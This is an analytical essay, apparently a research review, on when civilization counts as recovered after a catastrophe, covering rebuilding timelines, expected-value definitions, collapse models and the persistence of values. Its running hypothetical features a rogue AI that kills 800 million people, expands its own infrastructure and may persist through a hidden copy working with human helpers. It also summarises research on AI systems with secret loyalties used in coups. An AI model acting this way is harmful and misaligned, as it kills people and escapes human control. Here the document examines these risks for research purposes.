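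Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, gets a longer estimate by adding three historical stages. Moving from foraging to established farming typically takes about 2,000 years. Reaching the complexity of a pre-industrial state takes another 2,500, according to a study that fitted growth curves to 23 historical regions. The last stage, to a modern industrial economy, takes about 500 years, judging by the long decline in the share of people who work on farms. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This estimate assumes that recovery succeeds, with good conditions and a typical pace at each stage. Jehn is much less sure that industry would return at all.

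Baum and colleagues are more pessimistic than Rodriguez about whether lost industry would return. They think a society that lost agriculture would probably regain it, but they give lost industry only roughly even odds of ever returning. They present these odds in a hand-drawn sketch to stress that the estimates are tentative.

The disagreement is largely about what the single industrial revolution shows. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced agricultural civilizations and large trading networks but didn't industrialize, so Baum and colleagues suggest that Britain may have needed an unusual combination of conditions. But industry spread so quickly from Britain that no other country had much time to invent it independently, so a single case is weak evidence either way. Rodriguez's odds are also based on the assumption that people who survive long enough will eventually industrialize.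 Baum and colleagues think the climate may be stable enough for only a few thousand years at a time, which would leave much less time for that to happen.

In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews, Toby Ord reports that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. He finds the low figure hard to believe for civilization in general, since it has arisen independently more than five times. A return to farming and cities looks likely, but that argument does not extend to industry, and nobody has good grounds for a precise probability of a second industrial revolution.

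### Could population keep falling?

Population seems to be the easiest thing to rebuild. Rodriguez calculates in the same compilation that a world that had lost 90% of its people could replace them in about 100 years at 2.2% annual growth, the record global rate, reached in the 1960s. At about 1%, a rate she associates with farming societies, it would take about 240 years. But farming societies often grew much more slowly than that. At the average rate between 1000 and 1500, growing from 1 billion people to 8 billion would take around 2,000 years.

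The population might also never return to its old size. People in nearly every rich country now have too few children to replace themselves, and the habit of having small families would probably survive the catastrophe. Births might rise for a while if contraception became scarce and more children died young, but the faster the survivors rebuilt, the sooner those pressures would ease. The population could then peak below its old size and start to fall again, leaving fewer people to run a complex economy or find a way to reverse the decline.

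One reply is that groups with large families would gradually make up more of the population until growth resumed. This is plausible over many generations, but children do not always keep their parents' habits, and such groups often become more like their neighbours as they grow. Decline to extinction still looks unlikely, because a society too small to sustain industry would probably go back to having large families. It is much easier to imagine a rebuilt economy having fewer people than before for a long time.

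Civilization could count as rebuilt even if the population stayed smaller than before. Four billion people with good hospitals, working laboratories and enough engineers to maintain both would be more capable in most respects than eight billion subsistence farmers. The danger is that the population falls too low to sustain modern technology, and nobody knows exactly how low that is.

### Output without people

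Most writers on recovery assume that production depends on people, so that output falls when people die and rises when they rebuild. Baum and colleagues note a possible exception, in which automated technology keeps production going without human upkeep. In 2019, they thought technology was not automated enough for this. They also expected equally severe disasters to have broadly similar aftermaths whatever their cause, except where a new technology makes life worse than not existing. That expectation becomes weaker as AI becomes able to run more of the economy alone.

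In a variation on the hypothetical case, nobody orders a shutdown. The AI system still kills 800 million people, but automated mines, power stations and factories keep working and build more of themselves. Within ten years total output is 50% higher than before the catastrophe, but 70% of it goes into new machines and computing that no human asked for. The output available to people has therefore fallen by more than half, even though total output has grown.

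An observer could measure recovery by counting only the output that people consume or choose to invest, divided by the number of people. This measure would not show how much people depend on automation. If they live well but no longer know how to grow food or generate electricity without the machines, their comfort depends on systems that they may not be able to repair or safely switch off. A trial period with the AI systems disconnected would show how much of the rebuilt capacity the survivors can run themselves.

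## When are long-term prospects restored?

Output is back at its old level in year 40 of the hypothetical case, but humanity's chance of a good long-term future may still be lower than before the attack, or it may be higher if people have become more careful with dangerous technology.

The restored-prospects criterion is the hardest to apply because it concerns events that haven't happened yet. Before estimating any odds, an observer has to choose how to judge the future and what to compare it with.

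### Outcomes or prospects

We can define recovery by how humanity's future turns out or by how promising it looks at the time. Greaves considers both kinds of definition for existential catastrophe. Under the first kind, survivors have recovered if humanity's future actually goes well. This definition would count a reckless society that got lucky as recovered, but not one that rebuilt wisely and then died out after an asteroid impact.

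A standard based on outcomes can also lead to strange conclusions. In one of Greaves's examples, somebody helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who is born later and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. If only outcomes matter, the good deed was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this conclusion may be harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the result or would spend money to prevent it. But excluding such cases means counting only predictable losses, and then it is simpler to use expected value.

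On the version she leans towards, an event is an existential catastrophe if:

(expected value before − expected value given the event) > α × (expected value before − expected value given immediate, painless extinction)

The symbol α stands for a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose extinction scores 0 and humanity's prospects before the attack score 100. An attack that cut the score to 40 would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. If the score later returned to about 100, prospects would be restored, and at 80 they would be partly restored.

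Estimates of humanity's prospects can improve even when the prospects themselves do not. Suppose that in year 40 searchers find proof that engineers destroyed the last copy of the AI in year 1. Everyone becomes more hopeful, but the danger had already been gone for 39 years. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, estimates would fall if people found out the truth about the regime, but their prospects would be no worse than before. She would rather call this discovery evidence of a catastrophe than a catastrophe itself, so she considers what an event would cause and ignores what it reveals. By the same reasoning, finding the proof in year 40 is not the recovery, although it could lead to a fuller one if the council lifted the ban because of it.

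### Potential or expected value

Lost potential and lost expected value can differ greatly. In Greaves's "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover hardly reduces it, because an overthrow could still lead to that future. But the takeover greatly reduces expected value. If a good future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of a good future was 60% before the takeover, expected value falls from 60 to about 1.

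If we judge by potential, people living under this regime have lost nothing and have nothing to recover, which is hard to believe. The strict reading of potential also makes recovery impossible in every other case. Greaves notes that a future that has become impossible presumably cannot become possible again, so potential could fall but never rise. She even doubts that it could fall, since a freak quantum fluctuation might reassemble an extinct humanity.

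Ord has considered another reading, in which potential is the value to expect if humanity follows the best possible course of action. On that reading, the world in year 40 would look healthy, because the best course includes dissolving the council and lifting the ban safely. Greaves rejects this reading, arguing that many catastrophes are bad precisely because people are not expected to act so well afterwards. She concludes that "potential" should be understood as expected value. This meaning is also more useful for judging recovery, because survivors need to know what is likely to happen as well as what could happen.

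If rebels did overthrow the regime, expected value would rise from 1 back towards 60. Greaves would describe the whole sequence as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that greatly increases the expected value of humanity's future. Most recoveries would raise expected value by less. If the survivors of an attack have a 95% chance of rebuilding, the expected value of their future already includes most of the benefit of rebuilding, so actually rebuilding adds little.

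### Three baselines

The survivors in year 40 know about the attack, so their estimates of humanity's prospects already take it into account. To measure what they lost, they need a baseline from outside their own situation, which could be humanity's prospects before the catastrophe, its prospects if the catastrophe had not happened, or a fixed standard.

Survivors' prospects can be compared with prospects before the catastrophe or with what they would have been without it. These comparisons can give different answers, because prospects before a catastrophe include the risk of that catastrophe. Suppose there was a 20% chance of an attack, and the chance of a good future was 70% without the attack and 30% with it. The overall chance before the attack was then 62%. If the attack happens and the survivors' chance has risen to 65% by year 40, their prospects are better than people's were before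 the attack (62%), but worse than they would have been without it (70%).

The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes more predictable. If the attack had been 99% likely, earlier prospects would have been 30.4%. The attack would then have lowered them by less than half a percentage point, and the survivors would have "recovered" almost immediately. Greaves makes a similar point about her own definition, under which an event that was already nearly certain does not count as an existential catastrophe. Earlier prospects are therefore a poor measure of the harm a catastrophe does, but they are closer to what people ordinarily mean by recovery, which is getting back what one had.

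A fixed standard might require at least a 60% chance of a good future, or a risk of extinction below some level per century. Survivors could apply it without estimating what their prospects were before the catastrophe or what they would have been without it. But a society whose chance of a good future fell from 90% to 60% would pass despite its loss, and one that had never had more than a 40% chance would fail even if the catastrophe hadn't reduced it. A fixed standard is therefore better for deciding whether the world is safe enough than for deciding whether it has recovered.

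Restoring earlier prospects achieves little if they were poor. Suppose governments had been racing to build AI systems they could not control, and the chance of a good future was only 30%. If the attack frightened them into agreeing to verified limits on dangerous systems, the chance might rise to 45%. Humanity would have better prospects than before, despite 800 million deaths. The attack would still not have been good, even for the long term, because a much smaller accident might have led to the same limits.

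A catastrophe could also make people less careful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that disasters could make war more likely, which could speed up races between countries to build advanced AI and leave less room for compromise. Politics today is more peaceful and democratic than in most of history, so a large disruption may be more likely to make it worse than better. The essay treats the question as unsettled. In the hypothetical case, fear of AI led to a ban, but also to a council that nobody has removed.

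### Repeated collapse

A civilization that rebuilds its industry also regains the ability to destroy itself. Arepo therefore models the future as a series of possible collapses and recoveries, and asks how likely humanity is to become permanently secure before going extinct. The models are Markov chains, in which civilization is always in one of several states and has a fixed probability of moving from each state to the others.

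Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, describes a model whose states are extinction, pre-industrial society, industrial society, the present dangerous period, later dangerous periods, settlement of several isolated places, and settlement of other star systems. A "dangerous period" is one in which people have technology that could wreck civilization but no settlements isolated enough to survive a disaster elsewhere. The present one began with nuclear weapons in 1945. Arepo counts humanity as secure once it has settled at least two star systems or become safe in some other way.

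Arepo separates the present dangerous period from later ones because a rebuilt civilization would face different odds. Its people could learn from at least one catastrophe and would have the remains of earlier technology. But they would have almost no fossil fuels, and they would have to survive their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to where humanity is today.

In a more complex version, the chances of success can change with every collapse. If they fall quickly because each civilization uses up resources, humanity runs out of attempts before it runs out of time. Saving resources for later civilizations might then matter more than helping the next one recover quickly. A nuclear war that destroyed materials would do more lasting damage than a pandemic that left them intact. A shutdown of power and networks would be more like the pandemic in this respect. If the chances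 fall slowly but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, humanity may need many attempts. Pollution that lowered the odds of each by even a few tenths of a percent could then cause a large total loss.

A third version follows the dangerous period year by year, so it can include smaller setbacks. Arepo gives the example of an economic depression that sets progress back ten years when the risk of a civilization-wrecking catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The extra ten years add about 2% to the risk. If such a catastrophe would cut humanity's chance of success by a fifth, the depression lowers that chance by about 0.4%. On the same assumptions, losing 40 years in the hypothetical case would lower it by about 1.5%, even if the attack did no other lasting damage.

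### A worked example

A simpler model than Arepo's shows how rebuilding and prospects can come apart. An industrial civilization succeeds for good with probability s, is lost for good with probability e, or suffers a setback with probability c. These three probabilities add up to 1. After a setback, the survivors rebuild industry with probability r and face the same three possibilities again. If the chances never change, the overall chance of success, P, is the chance of succeeding on this attempt plus the chance of a setback, then rebuilding, then succeeding later:

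P = s + crP, so P = s/(1 − cr)

With s = 0.5, e = 0.2, c = 0.3 and r = 0.9, the chance of success is 0.685 before a setback. Just after a setback it is 0.616, because the survivors have only a 90% chance of rebuilding. If they rebuild, it returns to 0.685. The table compares this case with two others in which later attempts have different odds from the first. In all three, the first attempt has s = 0.5 and e = 0.2, and c and r stay the same throughout. All the numbers are invented.

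| Later attempts | Chance before a setback | Just after it | Once industry is back | Share of prospects restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first (s = 0.5, e = 0.2) | 0.685 | 0.616 | 0.685 | 100% |
| Worse (s = 0.4, e = 0.3) | 0.648 | 0.493 | 0.548 | 85% |
| More careful (s = 0.6, e = 0.1) | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.822 | 114% |

Later attempts might have worse odds, for example because fuel is scarce or the survivors have worse values. If so, rebuilding industry restores only about 85% of humanity's earlier prospects. The world could then recover its industry completely and still have permanently lost about a seventh of its chance of success.

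If the survivors become more careful, humanity's prospects are better just after the setback than they were before it, even though no factory has reopened and there is a 10% chance that none ever will. Caution only has to improve the odds a little for this to happen. In the example, it raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

If the odds don't change, the share of prospects that survives a setback equals r, the probability that people rebuild. Rodriguez's range of 97% to 99.99% implies a loss of 3% at most. Baum and colleagues give lost industry a roughly 50% chance of ever returning, which would imply a loss of about half. In the hypothetical case, most factories are intact and r is close to 1, so the lasting effect on prospects depends almost entirely on whether the next attempt is better or worse than the last.

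The choice of baseline matters in this model too. Without a setback, the first attempt would have ended in either success or permanent loss. If the ratio between those two stayed the same, the chance of success would have been 0.714 (0.5/0.7). Against that baseline, survivors with worse odds regain only 77% of their prospects once they rebuild, and even survivors with the same odds as before regain only 96%.

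Arepo suspects that, on some plausible assumptions, the expected loss from a survivable catastrophe would be comparable to the loss from extinction. In the simple model, this would require a rebuilt civilization to be in a far worse position than ours. For example, if survivors had only an even chance of rebuilding, and every later attempt had a 10% chance of success and a 60% chance of permanent loss, a setback would lower the chance of success from 0.518 to 0.059, a fall of 89%.

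The simple model treats every success as equally good and every permanent loss as equally bad. Arepo's versions also leave out changes in values, include long-lasting totalitarian governments only as part of the average odds, and by design contain little detail about AI. They help show which assumptions matter, but the survivors in year 40 could not use them to work out their actual odds.

### Delay or a permanently lower path

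A catastrophe can lower the value of the future even if humanity eventually succeeds. It could delay everything good that was going to happen, or it could make the whole future somewhat worse. These losses may look similar for the first few centuries but differ enormously in size.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment, so that the area under it is the total value of the future. A delay moves the curve to the right. If humanity's end date is fixed, the cost is roughly:

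(value per year at the end − value per year now) × length of the delay

A permanent proportional reduction, which Ord calls a diminution, squashes the whole curve downwards. A reduction of 5% costs 5% of everything.

Suppose humanity has a billion years ahead of it, and nearly all of those years will be far better than today. A delay of 1,000 years in reaching that level loses about a millionth of the future's value. A permanent 5% reduction loses 50,000 times as much, the same as a delay of 50 million years. The gap is smaller in a shorter future, and if humanity had only 20,000 years left, the two losses would be about equal.

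This comparison makes some economic losses look less important for humanity's long-term prospects. If an economy halved and then resumed its old 2% annual growth, economists would call the loss permanent. In Ord's framework, it would be only a 35-year delay, provided that output eventually levels off at the same height either way.

Ord assumes that the value of different periods can be added, that a year of happiness counts the same whenever it occurs, and that the future is finite. These assumptions fit several views about population, but not the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. He also sums value only from the present onwards, which leaves out people who have already died.

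Whether a delay does lasting harm depends on how humanity's future eventually ends. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* suggests that a civilization might die of old age, run out of resources or end in a sudden catastrophe. If the end comes from outside, for example when the sun burns out, a delay uses up time that humanity cannot get back. But if people will eventually destroy themselves with a technology they have yet to invent, a thousand-year delay could also postpone the end by a thousand years. Humanity would then lose none of its later achievements, and the extra years would be a benefit as long as life in them was better than nothing.

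Delay can also add risks that this calculation leaves out. If survivors faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from natural disasters each century, a 1,000-year delay would carry a risk of about 0.1%. That is a thousand times the loss from the delay itself in the billion-year example.

Most lower paths are probably not permanent. Ord warns that many apparently lasting improvements would have happened later anyway, and later generations may similarly repair damage that seems lasting. A 5% reduction that lasted 10,000 years and then disappeared would remove only half a millionth of the value of a billion-year future, less than the 1,000-year delay would. For the loss to approach 5%, something has to stop people from ever repairing the damage. In year 40, nobody can be sure whether the council's ban will end after two centuries, which would make it a delay, or last as long as humanity does,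 which would make it a lower path.

### Estimates of lost potential

Few researchers have estimated how much of humanity's long-term prospects a survivable disaster would destroy. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) did so for a worldwide loss of industry in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. They mainly considered solar storms, cyberattacks and high-altitude nuclear explosions as causes, but note that people might also cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, as governments do in the hypothetical case.

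The researchers polled the audience of a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. On average, the audience thought that a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 16%, given the preparations in place at the time. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, supplied his own figures for a second model, which averaged 7%.

The 16% average is a rough estimate. Respondents chose from four broad ranges, and the researchers recorded everyone who chose the highest, 10% to 100%, as having answered 30%. Half of the audience chose that range, so their answers account for about 15 of the 16 percentage points. The average would have been about 6% if they had all meant 10%, and about 51% if they had all meant 100%. The respondents had also just heard a presentation on the subject, and people who attend such a conference are unlikely to be typical even of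 experts.

Estimates for smaller disasters differed much more. In a separate survey, researchers who study global catastrophic risks estimated an average loss of 13% from a 10% shortfall in the world's food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) also used a survey of such researchers for one version of its model. The 2021 paper used the 13% figure for the loss of a tenth of the world's industry, since that could cause a similar food shortage. Sandberg put the loss in that case at only 0.4%. It seems odd that a 10% food shortfall should do nearly as much lasting harm as the loss of all industry. The two groups answered different questions in different formats, which may explain part of this. Some respondents may also have expected the shortage to lead to nuclear war.

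Denkenberger and colleagues describe several ways a survivable disaster could do such lasting damage. Problems such as lost knowledge and scarce fuel could hinder rebuilding. The trauma could also make later disasters more likely, including global totalitarianism. The catastrophe might also worsen people's values, and future AI might then lock those values in. But losing industry would delay advanced AI, so the values might fade first.

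"Potential" in these estimates is best read as expected value, so a 16% loss could mean a 16% chance of losing everything, a certain loss of 16%, or anything in between. For comparison, a setback in the worked example cuts the chance of success by 10% if later attempts have the same odds and by 24% if they have worse odds.

The poll and Sandberg's figures differ even more on how much preparation would help. The audience's answers implied that spending about $30 million on communications, instructions and planning would reduce the long-term loss by 40% on average, while Sandberg estimated 3%.

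### If the danger never ends

These calculations give enormous weight to a future that may never come. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction risk is high should expect humanity's future to be short, and so should think less is at stake in protecting it.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r (not the chance of rebuilding in the worked example). The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Halving this century's risk adds the value of half a century in either case, which is valuable but far from astronomical.

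Assuming that the future improves over time does not change this result much if the risk remains high, because humanity is unlikely to survive to the more valuable centuries. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from today. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 4.5 centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly 50,000 if it is 0.2%.

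People who believe that present risk is high and that the future is very valuable usually also believe that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad agrees that this would change the result. If risk stayed at 20% per century for two centuries and then fell to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 16 centuries. If it stayed at 20% for 50 centuries, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend, but the second might be wiser to enjoy the time they have, because they will almost certainly die whatever they do.

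Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce the risk so much, so quickly. In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. The result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, but they have good reason to leave that expense to others.

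His paper does not discuss disasters with survivors separately, but its argument also applies to them. On the simplest model with a 20% risk, permanently reducing the value of the future by 5% is as bad as losing 20 years at the present level. Forty years in which life is half as good as before the catastrophe would be equally bad. Rebuilding quickly would then matter about as much as avoiding lasting damage, and it would no longer make sense to neglect either for the other.

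The harm from a delay also depends on the risk of extinction during it. If survivors faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, they would have only an 11% chance of surviving a 1,000-year delay, so humanity could lose most of its future instead of a millionth of it. If most of the risk came from technology the survivors had lost, they would be much safer while they rebuilt, and the delay would again do little harm.

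In the worked example, a civilization can succeed "for good", which assumes that Thorstad is wrong. Arepo thinks this is possible because a disaster on one world would be unlikely to reach all the others. That argument is reasonable for pandemics and nuclear war, but weaker for a hostile AI that could travel between settlements. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Survivors who had banned large-scale computing could not use AI this way.

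Uncertainty about who is right is a reason to take the long future seriously, unless a safe future is very unlikely. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that risk will stay at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after two centuries. The safe future is worth so much more that it accounts for about 95% of the total expected value, so this observer should still care a great deal about restoring humanity's prospects. If the observer gives the safe future only a 0.1% chance, it accounts for about 14%, and most of the expected value lies in the next few centuries.

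## Does it count if worse values or institutions remain?

By year 40 of the hypothetical case, a generation has grown up under a council that nobody has removed. Suppose these people also trust strangers less than their grandparents did and inform on neighbours who keep old computers. The output figures would not reflect any of this. Some of these changes might help keep a surviving AI contained, but they could also lower the chance of a good long-term future.

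### Would values get worse?

In 2015 Nick Beckstead argued that a global catastrophe could stall or even reverse social progress, especially if it hit the most important regions hardest and left open societies weaker relative to authoritarian ones. *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (Aldred 2022) quotes a passage in which Beckstead imagines a culture hostile to openness and tolerance becoming permanent. Such a civilization might master every technology and settle other star systems but still fall far short of what humanity could have achieved.

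William MacAskill applies a similar argument to AI in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which lists failed takeover attempts by misaligned AI among the disasters that could kill billions without ending humanity. He expects such a disaster to do lasting damage. It might destroy existing democracies. He thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again, so whatever replaced those democracies would probably be less democratic. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and impartial, and less open to new moral ideas. Both predictions are his own judgements.

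The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests how a catastrophe might leave worse values or institutions behind. Frightened people who are struggling to get by have less energy to care about the suffering of others. Conflicts also lead to more conflicts, since each side believes the other started it. The Second World War, for example, would not have happened without the First.

Some of the faults in year 40 may be older than the attack. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated or badly led. The same is probably true of a world that let an AI system kill 800 million people. If its institutions were already weak, an observer who assumed they had been sound would blame the catastrophe for faults it did not cause.

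### Reasons to expect democracy to return

The idea of running history again fits some catastrophes much better than others. If a few thousand foragers survived, they would have to build political institutions almost from nothing. In the hypothetical case, nine in ten people survive and remember elections, courts and newspapers. They are continuing history under bad conditions, so the rarity of democracy in the distant past is weaker evidence about their chances.

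Democracy may have been less rare in the distant past than it looks. By one rough count of 74 major civilizations, it arose independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. The other democracies on the list all had cultural roots in these, especially in Greece. If each of 50 isolated societies had the same 4-in-74 chance of inventing democracy, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one of them would.

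This is weak evidence. The AI model Claude compiled the list and scored each civilization, and a person quickly checked only the borderline cases. The total depends on how much voting or consultation makes a society democratic, and on how to judge whether an ancient society borrowed the idea. One democracy among 50 societies would also be far from a democratic world. It is more encouraging that the idea spread so far from a handful of origins, because survivors with books and memories would not need to invent it again.

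Democracy might also return because industry favours it. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish "inclusive" institutions, which give many people a share in government, from "extractive" ones, which let a small group exploit the rest. In their theory, only inclusive institutions can sustain innovation, though extractive ones can still produce growth while a country's technology is far behind the most advanced.

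If the theory is right, it is less reassuring for the first few decades than for the long run. Rebuilding survivors are behind the old technological frontier and can grow by copying technology that existed before the catastrophe, and extractive governments perform well in that situation. The council could point to 40 years of growth as proof of its competence. The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers technology more inevitable than democracy, because rival states force each other to adopt new technology but not to hold elections. It cites present-day China as a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy.

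The type of disaster matters too. Democracies might come through some catastrophes better than other countries, for example if a nuclear winter spared parts of the southern hemisphere. A shutdown of networks and power would probably do the most harm where people depend on them most, which includes many rich democracies. Even if democracy is likely to return, the average country could end up less democratic than it is today, because today's level is unusually high.

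Evidence about cooperation after violence is mixed. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems that neither could solve alone. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. Estimates for Japan by Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi suggest that bombing can also turn voters away from militarism. But a summer camp is a poor model of a ruined world, and the First World War led to a second instead of a lasting peace.

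An AI attack might unite people more than a war does, because the enemy would not be another nation. But it might also divide them in a new way if a hidden copy of the AI could be working through human helpers. Anyone might then come under suspicion, and a government could accuse its opponents of helping the AI. This evidence doesn't justify confidence about whether values would get worse after a catastrophe.

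### Recovering technology but not values

Aldred separates the recovery of science, technology and the economy from the recovery of political systems and values. He asks readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and the survivors later regain all the old technology. He guesses that values would end up worse in 50 of these worlds, similar in 20 and better in 30. He thinks survivors of a collapse would almost certainly regain technology. On his figures, the chance of recovery is close to 100% if only technology counts, but about 50% if values must also be no worse than before.

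His question is about the long run, so a world whose values got worse for two centuries and then returned to their old course would count as "similar". His 50% is therefore a forecast of lasting decline, a much stronger claim than MacAskill's prediction that people would be less trusting after a catastrophe.

The people who answered Aldred disagreed widely. One put the chance of worse values at 69% and of better values at only 1%, while another leaned slightly towards better, at 55% to 45%. Charles Guthmann gave each of the three outcomes a third and said he had almost no idea. David Manheim thought that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99% of people died, although a collapse of norms might do irreparable damage. These are guesses from a handful of forum users, and they mainly show how little evidence anyone has.

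Much of their disagreement is about how lucky we are to have today's values. If these values are better than 90% of those history could have produced, a fresh start would do worse nine times in ten, but only half the time if they are average. One reader argued that we have been lucky, because less liberal empires could have dominated the world while it was modernizing. Manheim replied that a world shaped by different empires might have adopted a more egalitarian view of economics much earlier. Survivors would inherit at least some of the moral progress people had already made, however, so they would not be making a fresh start.

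Technology and values are also less independent than Aldred's split suggests. Gruetzemacher cites Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* for the view that the quality of a recovery affects existential risk. Quality includes restoring democratic government and preserving continuity in what people know and how they find things out. A society that failed at both might rebuild its laboratories and then handle the next dangerous technology badly. In that case, worse institutions would count as a harm even to someone who cared only about survival.

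Worse values or institutions could greatly reduce humanity's prospects even if they never caused another disaster. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century but, if it survives, achieves only 10% of the value of the best future it could realistically reach. The expected value is therefore 8% of that best future. If worse values permanently cut the 10% to 7.5%, the expected value would fall to 6%, the same as if the chance of survival had dropped from 80% to 60%.

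### Whose values set the standard?

Aldred's examples of good values are democracy, individualism, equality and secularism. Billions of religious people would not agree that a more secular world is better. Even people who share his list may disagree about how much change matters. Guthmann points out that if values could be scored from 0 to 100 and the present world scored 50, "similar" might mean anything from 33 to 67, or only 49 to 51. With the narrower range, almost every future would count as better or worse than the present.

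Judging the survivors by the values of people before the catastrophe would count every later change of mind as damage, even if it seems natural to use the values of those who suffered the loss. Many Europeans in 1700 would have been horrified by a society that tolerated atheists, and we do not think their horror proves that such a society is bad. If the survivors had larger families, prayed more and refused to talk to machines, some people from 2026 would dislike living among them, but that would not show that the survivors' society was worse than ours.

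Judging the survivors by their own values has a more serious flaw, because whoever rules them can influence those values. Schools and censorship already do this to some extent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that a dictatorship with sufficiently advanced technology could go much further and design its citizens to approve of it. Those citizens would sincerely report that the world had recovered, and a standard based on their values would wrongly count the dictatorship as a recovery.

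MacAskill offers a way to judge which values are better without favouring either generation. People who believe in objective moral facts can ask whether the survivors' values are closer to the truth, and those who don't can ask which values they would hold after "some ideal reflective process". Nobody can carry out such a process, but the idea helps distinguish a change people reached by argument from one a ruler imposed by fear. If the survivors gave up eating meat after long debate, a sceptic from 2026 would have some reason to reconsider. But if they stopped criticizing the council because critics disappeared, their silence would be no evidence that the council was right.

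MacAskill also warns against committing now to any particular vision of an ideal future, since people still have so much to learn. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Such a society would plausibly have very low existential risk, allow many moral outlooks to flourish, keep many futures open, and make major decisions thoughtfully.

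This is a better standard for recovery than Aldred's list, because a religious society and a secular one could both meet it. It still isn't neutral, since a government certain that it already had the truth would see no point in letting rival outlooks flourish. Anyone who uses the standard has to defend the view that people can be wrong about morality and need a way to find out. That view is easier to defend than secularism or individualism, and the history of moral mistakes gives it considerable support.

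### Reversible or locked in

Temporary losses usually harm the long-term future far less than permanent ones, so an observer scoring the council needs to estimate how long it will last as well as how badly it rules.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if how it would turn out in the long run was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Values become locked in globally when powerful people could once have ended up with many different values, but now will almost certainly keep to a small subset of them. MacAskill prefers this definition to the idea, which people often hold, that a locked-in society is one nobody is able to change. He argues that this idea misses some of the most important cases, in which the rulers could change society at any time but never want to.

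By this definition, lock-in comes in degrees and can be good. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have helped some liberal values last for a very long time by writing them into the Constitution. But even a good set of values would keep its mistakes if nobody could ever revise it, and the people who locked it in would be the least likely to notice those mistakes.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) advises organizations that hand decisions to AI to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. This would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. The same questions apply to the council. Does anyone outside it know how to run a ministry or an election? Can its opponents meet, publish and see the evidence about the AI threat? After 40 years, most people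 who held office before the attack would be dead or retired, so society could lose the ability to replace the council even without any obstruction from the council.

### Control regained by a few

After the shutdown, the council controls AI. Its powers would be unusually hard to end, because verifying that the threat has gone may take decades. Gruetzemacher also doubts whether governments' existing plans for functioning in a national emergency would be robust.

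The tools for fighting a rogue AI could be just as useful against human opponents. Gruetzemacher discusses RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would search networks for the rogue system and destroy it. To work, it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Whoever controlled it could also use it to search for dissidents.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought's summary lists three dangers: AI systems might be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution; they might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect; or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

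Past coups needed soldiers and officials to obey, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove this obstacle. The council's computing ban might then make a seizure of power easier. If the ban exempts government machines used to look for the rogue AI, it gives the council the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Citizens could not build their own systems to check what the council's were doing.

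The proposed safeguards include requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting senior leaders' access, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee its use. These measures would be hard to introduce after a catastrophe, when only one supplier might still be working and courts and parliaments might not have met for months. Governments could decide in advance who would supervise an emergency council and how those supervisors would communicate if the networks were down.

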